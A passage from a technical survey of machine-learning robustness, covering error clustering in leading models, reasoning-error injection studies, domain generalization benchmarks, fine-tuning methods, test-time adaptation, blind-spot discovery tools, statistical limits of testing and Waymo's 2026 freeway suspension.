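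$$0.97^4\approx 0.885$$

or 88.5% of the time. The measured 85.8% for sixteen tries is about what five independent tries would give, because the errors cluster.

A typical leading model makes at least one mistake in 14.2% of families. If 3% of all its answers are wrong, about 21% of its answers in those families are wrong. This is better for users than having the errors spread across all families, because testers can look for the weak families and users can avoid relying on the model there. But it also makes the 97% average a poor estimate of accuracy on any particular kind of question.

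The ceiling score would be an even worse guide, because it hardly differs between the best and worst of these models. One model succeeded at least once on 98.7% of families but was consistent on only 18.6%. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

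Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This share depends partly on how many questions include a picture, but Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. Reasoning cannot easily correct for a misread picture, because every later step starts from the wrong facts. A high score on written mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can count mugs in a picture, even if both tasks require only elementary arithmetic.

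### Errors in the working

The standard examples of such failures used to be reworded school math problems. In 2024, researchers used a test called GSM-Symbolic to show that changing the names or rearranging the wording often made models fail problems they had previously solved. The best models now have much less trouble with this. Three quarters of the questions in Humanity's First Exam are variants of another question, and the top models still get at least 96% of all questions right on a single try.

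A harder test puts the mistake into the reasoning itself. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school problems and asked them to finish. Each model received a correct version and an altered one, with 100 problems for each type of alteration. In one problem, the altered steps included the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini used 54 in the next step and got the wrong answer. On another problem with an arithmetic error, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and corrected it.

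| Model | Accuracy after correct steps (%) | Accuracy after an arithmetic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The last four models had the same ordinary accuracy, but after an arithmetic error their scores differed by up to 30 points. The ordinary test was too easy to distinguish them, and with 100 problems, a score of 98% has a margin of error of almost three points. A harder mathematics test would probably have put Claude Sonnet 4.5 well ahead of Ministral 8B. The result is evidence against using an easy test to predict robustness, but much weaker evidence against the idea that more capable models are more robust.

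Larger models handled arithmetic errors much better. The two smallest lost 56 and 58 points of accuracy, while the largest lost at most 8. Aravindan and Kejriwal divided each model's accuracy after altered steps by its accuracy after correct ones, and found that this ratio rose by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in size. The exact figure is uncertain because they had to guess the sizes of the commercial models.

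Model size helped much less with other alterations. When the steps switched to a different unit, such as seconds instead of hours, the ratio rose by only 0.065 per tenfold increase in size, and GPT-5.2 lost 8 points. Some of those losses may come from the marking, since a question like "How long will it take?" doesn't specify a unit. Adding irrelevant sentences hardly affected any model except the smallest, so larger models had little room to improve.

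A large model may also do well without detecting the error. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that if a model can answer a question just as well without seeing any of the steps, its accuracy when given altered steps does not show how it uses them. School problems are easy enough for large models to solve from scratch. How the model got the answer does not matter to someone who only wants the right one, but a company that plans to have one model continue another's work on a problem too hard for either to solve alone should not expect the same resistance to errors.

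### What would settle the question

In the most useful experiment, researchers would remove a whole category of atypical input from a large training set and train many models on what remains, as the follow-up study did for sketches and paintings. They would measure ordinary accuracy with a test hard enough to separate the best models. They would also keep models from different stages of training, including some with ordinary accuracy below the best, so that they could detect a trade-off like the one on the tumour slides.

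They could then compare models with the same accuracy on ordinary data. If these models scored within two or three points of each other on the removed category, a separate test would do little to help a buyer choose between them, although someone would still have to measure how far accuracy falls for models in general. If they differed by 30 points, as the models did after arithmetic errors, buyers would have to test each one. The experiment would need repeating for several types of input, because the evidence so far suggests that the answer varies by type.

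Removing a category from the training data is easiest when people agree on its boundaries. Even for sketches, the classifier put many pictures in an ambiguous group. It would be harder to find every recording with a slight Austrian accent or every scan showing an early stage of a rare disease. Only the developers of the leading commercial models have those models' training data, so outsiders cannot run the experiment on them without the developers' help.

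## Do training methods made for robustness beat ordinary training?

A model's failure on atypical data counts against ordinary training only if another method would have done better. A fair test gives each method the same network, data and amount of tuning. Papers that introduced new methods often compared them under unequal conditions, and many of the advantages shrank or disappeared when other teams made the conditions equal. The methods that still did clearly better mostly had examples of the rare cases to learn from.

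### DomainBed and the choice of a model

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test built from seven image-recognition tasks. Each task has pictures from several sources, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all the sources but one and is scored on its accuracy on the source left out. The study compared ordinary training with eight methods made for robustness, each with 20 random choices of settings, and repeated the whole comparison three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

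Each method produces 20 candidate models, and one must be chosen to represent it. Developers normally pick the model with the best validation score, but here the validation data come from the training sources, where any shortcut still works. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so choosing by validation score would favour a model that relies on colour, even if the same method had also produced one that relies on shape.

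Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore compared three rules for choosing. The figures are percentages of right answers on the source left out.

| How to choose the model | Ordinary training, all tasks | Best special method, all tasks | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training sources | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
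| Hold out each training source in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Validation data from the test source | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under every rule for choosing settings, the best special method averaged less than one point above ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage on the coloured digits, but only under a rule that uses labelled data from the supposedly new source. A developer who had such labels could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose its settings.

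Ordinary training also did better than earlier papers had suggested. On the task with paintings and cartoons it reached 85.7%, while the best published result for a method made for robustness was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they accept that rival methods might benefit from the same changes. They doubt that every task is realistic, since anyone who needed to recognise cartoons could collect a few and label them.

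### Replies from the methods' proponents

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well many methods perform, because the shortcut in the validation data misleads model selection. This is true of the coloured digits but explains little about the other six tasks, where the best robustness method averaged 71.0% and ordinary training 70.7% even when the validation data came from the test source.

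Another reply is that ordinary training looks good only when the test is too easy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the standard methods do badly on coloured digits when the test source reverses the link between colour and label. When the researchers added a source with a similar reversal, accuracy on the worst source came much closer to accuracy on a typical one. A benchmark without a reversal can therefore hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. But the remedy here was more varied data, which supporters of ordinary training also recommend.

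Papers on newer methods report gains over ordinary training. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports scores of 53.7% for its method and 47.8% for ordinary training on pictures from wildlife cameras in new places. Such gains need checking, because results for the same method differ between laboratories. The IB-ERM method had a published score of 56.4% on the same wildlife pictures, ten points above DomainBed's later figure of 46.1% for ordinary training. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ordinary training 49.0%.

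*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the networks in these tests usually start from pretrained weights, which may already contain information about the supposedly unseen source. This problem affects every method tested.

### A new hospital and a rare group

DomainBed's tasks are partly artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from real use. With ordinary training, a model that looks for tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on new slides from hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on slides from another hospital. A model that detects toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average, but only 56.0% accurate on its worst group of comments, when comments were grouped by the demographic groups mentioned in them.

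| Accuracy (%) | Tumours, new hospital | Toxic comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | 56.0 |
| CORAL, which makes features from different sources statistically similar | 59.5 | 65.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 64.2 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 70.0 |

No special method beat ordinary training at the new hospital. The ranking of the methods there is uncertain, because repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of six to eight points. On the comments, group DRO gained 14 points over ordinary training. CORAL and invariant risk minimisation also gained, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their software, which trained those two methods on the rare groups more often. Across the eight other datasets, the only improvement was 1.8 points for CORAL on the wildlife-camera dataset.

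A method could give the rare comments more weight because they were already in the training data with labels. The training data included nothing from the new hospital, so each method relied on an assumption, based on the other hospitals, about what would stay the same, and that assumption could be wrong.

### Simple balancing

A developer may not need a special method if the benefit comes from showing the model more rare cases. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two simple ways of doing this on four datasets, including Waterbirds and the toxic comments. One, reweighting, draws examples from small groups more often. The other, subsampling, discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 pictures in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

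| Average worst-group accuracy (%) | Model chosen by worst-group validation accuracy | Model chosen by average validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO's lead in the middle column comes from one dataset of sentence pairs, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39.

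The rule for choosing a model mattered more than the training method. Idrissi and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 15.6 points by choosing the model that did best on its worst group. Switching to group DRO added only another 7 points. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with this rule reached 85.5%, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had measured with standard settings. Group DRO scored 87.1%, so careful tuning removes most of its advantage on that dataset.

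### Which rare cases the methods help with

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records. They separated four kinds of shift. In one experiment, they split each network into its last layer and everything before it, and balanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed compared with ordinary training.

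| Kind of shift | Example | Balancing for the last layer | Balancing for the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Waterbirds usually appear on water | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare class | Few patients have the disease | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attribute | Few patients belong to one ethnic group, sick or healthy | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Unseen attribute | A background that never occurs in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

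The gains for shortcuts and rare classes support Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that ordinary training often learns the right features but weights them badly. The argument does not extend to cases where a group itself is rare, because the features also need improving there. Nothing in this experiment helped with attributes missing from the training data. However, Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently when the network was pretrained on a larger, more varied dataset.

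A developer without group labels still has class labels, and can pick the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points below the best possible choice when models were picked this way, and 15.0 points below when they were picked by overall accuracy.

Higher worst-group accuracy tended to come with lower precision on the worst class, meaning that a larger share of the cases the model assigned to that class did not belong there. For example, a model that marks more X-rays as showing disease will catch more disease in a neglected group, but it will also lead to further tests for more healthy people.

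### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made the same comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains from eight special methods as marginal. That fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but it understates some of the other gains. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.9% for recognising actions in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, and from 69.9% to 78.2% for diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions.

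A developer would have trouble using these gains, because the method that did best on the kitchen data with video and sound came last on the motors, below ordinary training. The scores also remained far below those of models trained on data from the new conditions, which diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly.

Research on shortcuts has also tested harder cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare group between training and testing. Most methods lost accuracy on their worst group, and one that had done very well on the original celebrity portraits fell by about 34.7%. Group labels therefore seem to give limited protection if the rare cases change after training. A robustness method did beat ordinary training in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation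 Mitigation* (2025), which used a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appears on its usual background. Learning from Failure, which needs no group labels, reached 61.5% on the worst group, against 46.4% for ordinary training.

Robustness methods seem to help less when the starting model is already strong. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), information about a picture's style improved accuracy for most pretrained models, but little or not at all for the largest. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label each part of a picture, reports that researchers used to look for ways to learn general features from their own data, but now try to preserve the ones a pretrained model already has.

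### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

Those features are hard to preserve. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning, which means training all its layers further on examples of their own task. They can instead train only a new last layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on ordinary data (85% against 83%) but lower average accuracy on shifted data (59% against 66%).

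Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features the training data use and leaves the others as they were, so the two no longer fit together. A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose the right answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the model computes

$$\hat y = v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

The b's belong to the pretrained layers and v is the last layer. All three start at 1. x₂ is always zero in the training data and is nonzero only in atypical inputs.

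- If the developer trains only the last layer, v rises to 2. The output is then 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right for every input.
- If the developer fine-tunes everything in small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2, which makes each of them about 1.41. Nothing in the training data changes b₂. The output is 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is perfect on the training data and about 30% too low for the part that depends on x₂.

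The distortion happens because v starts at the wrong value, so Kumar and colleagues train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2, so fine-tuning would change nothing. In their experiments, the two-step method was about 1 point better than plain fine-tuning on ordinary data and 10 points better on shifted data. Plain fine-tuning can still beat training only the last layer on shifted data if the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small.

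### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repair the damage afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each number in the original model with the same number in the fine-tuned one:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The recommended α is 0.5 when nothing better is known, so a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, but it works here because one model was fine-tuned from the other, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights.

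On five shifted versions of ImageNet, WiSE-FT improved the accuracy of CLIP models by 4 to 6 points over earlier fine-tuning methods, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues also tested six other shifts, weighting the original and fine-tuned models equally (α = 0.5). Compared with plain fine-tuning, WiSE-FT raised shifted accuracy by 3.5 points on satellite pictures, 6.2 on wildlife cameras and 23.2 on one set of video frames, and it never lowered accuracy on ordinary data by more than 0.3 points. The averaged model takes no more computing to run than either model alone.

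This is unusually good evidence for a robustness method, since it covers many shifts and the method barely lowers ordinary accuracy. The developer needs the original model's weights to use it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same averaging to language models and improved their results on mathematics problems, but these were standard tests, so the results provide little evidence about atypical inputs.

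### Adapting the model while it runs

Test-time adaptation changes a model after release, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known method is Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20. Wang and colleagues chose this target because confident predictions are more often right and damaged pictures make predictions less confident. For each batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

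1. It rescales the network's internal features by their mean and spread in the new batch, instead of the values from training.
2. It makes its predictions and calculates their average entropy.
3. It adjusts one multiplier and one offset per feature to lower the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.
4. It keeps the adjustments for the next batch.

On the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, the error rate was 44.0% with Tent, 49.9% with the rescaling alone, and 51.7% with AugMix, which changes the training examples instead.

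But low entropy does not guarantee right answers. A model that labels every picture a cat with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. When Wang and colleagues applied Tent to a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers in street photographs, the error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Press (2025), in *Towards Robust Machine Learning*, tested adaptation methods over long streams of changing pictures and found that they often helped at first and then made the model worse. Lowering the entropy initially pulls similar pictures together inside the network, which makes them easier to classify. Continuing to lower it pushes the new pictures away from the region where the training pictures lie, and the last layer no longer classifies them correctly. The operator may not notice the decline because there are no labels to check against.

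*RDumb* (2023), which simply resets the model to its original state at regular intervals, outperformed the other methods in these tests. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval suits every case. It also found the long-run decline on paintings and other renditions, and in newer methods whose design should have prevented it.

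Other fixes make the updates more cautious. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA learns only from inputs whose predictions have low entropy, and SAR looks for settings at which small changes to the model hardly affect the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, which estimates the model's accuracy without labels by switching off random parts of the network and checking how often the predictions disagree. An operator could use this estimate to decide when to reset the model.

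### What robustness can cost

Training a model to resist deliberate attacks often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a classifier can use either one strong feature that is right 90% of the time or a majority vote of 101 weak features that are each right 60% of the time. If the weak features err independently, the vote is right about 98% of the time, so ordinary training produces a classifier that uses the vote. But an attacker who can flip every weak feature, but not the strong one, with tiny changes to the input can always make the vote wrong. Adversarial training therefore has to produce a classifier that ignores the weak features, which lowers its ordinary accuracy to 90%.

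Networks trained to withstand larger changes to their inputs lose more accuracy on unaltered inputs, as the provably robust image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition did. Adversarial training without proofs usually reduces accuracy less.

Another drawback is that a correction may work only on data from the place where it was developed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Group DRO and DANN, a method that removes information about the patient's group from the features, could close this gap on new Boston X-rays while keeping overall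 performance similar.

The models with the smallest gaps in Boston did not reliably have the smallest gaps in the other collections. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group. The relationship between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more. Overall diagnostic performance, by contrast, carried over well.

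One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly labeled sick women and sick men there as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

At new sites, DANN had the smallest average gaps, and picking the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Removing that information is not always desirable, since a patient's sex, for example, is medically relevant to breast cancer. Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found bigger gaps between patient groups for a leading chest X-ray model than for radiologists.

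### The mitigations compared

Whether robust training methods beat ordinary training depends largely on what data a developer can get from the new conditions. Tamang and colleagues divide the methods into those that need labelled data from those conditions, those that need only unlabelled data and those that need none. The evidence is weakest for the last group. A developer should usually start with well-tuned ordinary training on a strong pretrained model, balance the data for any known rare groups, and compare models by their performance on the worst group or class. More elaborate methods should then have to beat that result on data from a source not used in training.

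| Mitigation | Atypical data it helps with | What it needs | Best evidence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | Conditions the new data include | A source of such data | CLIP scored 60.2% on sketches, a conventional network 25.2% | Conditions still missing from the data |
| Balancing groups or group DRO | Rare groups in the training data | Group labels, or at least class labels | Worst group of toxic comments rose from 56.0% to 70.0% (Koh and colleagues) | New hospitals, and rare groups that change |
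| Last-layer retraining | Shortcuts and rare classes | A small balanced dataset | Worst group on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 89.0% without group labels (Yang and colleagues, 2023) | Features the network never learned |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Shortcuts whose strength varies between sources | Source labels and a reliable way to choose settings | Coloured digits rose from 58.5% to 70.2%, with validation data from the test source (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) | No average gain in DomainBed with ordinary validation, and none on tumour slides |
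| AugMix | Noise, blur and similar damage | Alterations that leave the answer unchanged | Errors on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 28.4% to 12.4% | Shortcuts that the alterations leave intact |
| Adversarial training and training for proofs | Small deliberate changes | A defined set of changes and extra computing | Proofs for 66.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255 | Lower ordinary accuracy, and changes outside the set |
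| Two-step fine-tuning | Large shifts that pretraining prepared the model for | A good pretrained model | About 10 points over plain fine-tuning (Kumar and colleagues) | Poor pretrained features |
| Weight averaging | Shifts on which fine-tuning does damage | Original and fine-tuned weights | 4 to 6 points on five ImageNet shifts (Wortsman and colleagues) | Networks without a shared starting point |
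| Test-time adaptation | Damage shared by many inputs in a row | Batches of unlabelled inputs | ImageNet-C errors fell from 49.9% to 44.0% (Wang and colleagues) | Decline over long streams, and some large shifts |

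## Do inspection tools find the failures that matter, and do repairs last?

Most methods that beat ordinary training need someone to know which cases the model gets wrong. Inspection tools are supposed to supply that knowledge. They are worth the effort if they help people find real weaknesses that ordinary tests miss and the resulting repairs still work on cases the inspector never saw.

### What people conclude from a slice

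Domino and similar tools show the user a group of pictures on which the model did badly, and the user has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained an image network to detect everyday objects and made 60 groups of pictures showing airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Domino produced 20 of the groups, and PlaneSpot, a similar tool built by some of the same researchers, produced another 20. The other 20 were random samples of the network's errors, which is what a developer would see by scrolling through its mistakes.

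Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they described where they thought the network failed, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The team then collected up to 40 pictures that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the object.

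| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Pictures in the group that fit the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino were still wrong, and users could not easily tell which ones. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Three people saw each group, and all three agreed on what it showed for only a quarter of the groups.

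A group with an obvious theme can mislead because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model recognises 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a tool returns only the 10% it gets wrong, the user sees a group with 0% accuracy and concludes that people in the picture confuse the model. The user can avoid this mistake by testing the model on other pictures that fit the group's description.

Johnson and colleagues had to leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each. Some of these descriptions may have been about rare conditions, which matter most for robustness, so the study may be least informative about those conditions.

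### Recovering planted blind spots

The study could not measure what the tools missed, since nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by creating the weaknesses themselves. They trained networks to detect squares in drawings of simple shapes, and deliberately mislabelled every training picture with a certain combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The networks learned to fail on that combination and were about 99% accurate on everything else.

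Each of 100 networks had between one and three blind spots, and each tool could return up to ten groups of pictures. A group counted towards a blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to that blind spot. A tool found a blind spot if the groups that counted towards it together covered at least 80% of it. The team repeated the experiment on photographs, with blind spots such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

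| Tool | Blind spots found, drawings | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even the best tool missed about half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier standard. The tools did worse when a network had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. On photographs, they also did worse when the blind spot was narrow, such as "elephants with people" rather than "zebras". Real models probably have many narrow weaknesses, so the figures for photographs may be optimistic. But weaknesses that come from wrong labels may be harder or easier to find than natural ones.

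PlaneSpot found more planted blind spots than Domino, but people drew fewer correct conclusions from its results, though this second difference could be due to chance. Even so, the tool that finds the most planted blind spots may not be the most useful to the people who interpret its results.

A serious natural fault can also go unnoticed for years in data that thousands of researchers use. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models, trained on much broader data, still lost about 4 to 5 points.

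None of the original validation pictures of cartons had the watermark. A tool that grouped validation errors could have flagged cartons, which ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the time, but was unlikely to reveal why.

### Explanations of single predictions

An inspector might try to find a shortcut by asking why the model gave a particular answer. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the pixels that most affected an answer. Concept methods measure how much the answer depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence methods list the training examples that contributed most to the answer.

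The team added a shortcut to training pictures, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained networks to depend on it. In one task, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients. They counted a network as flawed only if adding the shortcut to other pictures made the network choose the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

Heat maps highlighted the tag in pictures that had one, whether the network was flawed or sound. The team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. With the simplest method and pictures of dogs, the average was 0.71 for flawed networks and 0.76 for sound ones. An inspector could not have concluded from a highlighted tag that the network relied on it. Heat maps did not reliably reveal the background blur, even to someone looking for it.

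The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
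| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concepts made people somewhat more doubtful about the flawed model even without a warning. But a median rating of 3 is neutral, and only people who had both a warning and the concept method leaned towards rejecting the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. For now, the evidence supports using explanations to check a suspicion about something visible much more than relying on them to find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

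### What a passed inspection shows

Suppose a model always fails under a condition that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. The probability that a random test of 10,000 inputs contains no example of it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

so the test has a 90% chance of missing the problem entirely. A tester would need about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including even one example.

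The rule that n passed tests put the failure rate below about 3/n comes from the same calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the model passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%. A model that receives a million inputs a day could fail 300 times a day without exceeding it. Only ten of those failures would come from the rare condition, so the model could pass every test and still fail whenever the condition occurs. To show that the model fails in fewer than 10% of cases with the condition, the tester would need about 30 examples of it without a failure. Finding them by random sampling would take about three million inputs.

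Both calculations assume that the test inputs are independent random draws from the mix the model will receive in use. A company that tests a camera only in summer is certain to miss snow, however many pictures it takes. If roadworks become a hundred times more common after the test, the old bound no longer applies. If 10,000 video frames come from 100 car trips, they are not independent. Frames from the same trip are so similar that the test may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, which would give a bound of 3%.

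An inspector can produce a rare condition on purpose instead of waiting for it to appear in random inputs. Thirty staged lane closures could provide as much evidence about how a model handles closures as three million random inputs, provided that the staged closures resemble real ones and that someone thinks to test for them.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis through June 2026 and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. But the cars also repeatedly drove into freeway work zones, and California barred them from its freeways on 11 November. The injury-crash rate covers all of the cars' driving, so it can be low even if they repeatedly fail in one setting.

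The mileage is strong evidence about the ordinary mix of driving, though the company did the analysis itself. It provides little evidence about closures. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and one mile in 10,000 passes through or beside a freeway closure (both figures are invented). The cars would then have driven 27,000 such miles. Even if they were ten times as dangerous there as human drivers, the expected number of injury crashes would be 0.27, and the most likely number would be zero. The injury figure also doesn't count cases where a car enters a closure without hurting anyone.

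The incidents show that the cars could fail at road closures, a condition any road engineer would have anticipated. Potter reports several incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280, and describes a widely shared video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. These reports do not establish a failure rate, which would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

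The suspension shows that the regulator considered the risk unacceptable, based on possible harm as well as past harm. It does not show that the cars were worse than human drivers on freeways overall. Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides everywhere until it could fix the problem, which in effect removed freeways from the domain of use. It had offered these rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

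According to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026), the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Carscoops reported two recalls on one day in November, one of which still had no fix at the end of the month. A recall shows that a company has acknowledged a fault, but it is weak evidence that the repair works. Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 over safety problems and then resumed them. Whatever it changed in between did not prevent the ban, so the case raises at least as much doubt about repair as about discovery.

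### Testing repairs on fresh cases

The most encouraging evidence on repair comes from AdaVision, where retraining made a classifier much more accurate on new pictures of the kinds that users had found it often got wrong. Those pictures came from the same web collection as the training pictures, so Gao and colleagues also tested the classifier on pictures from Google Images. Its accuracy on these rose from 76.7% to 90.6%. Retraining on ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it only to 82.9%.

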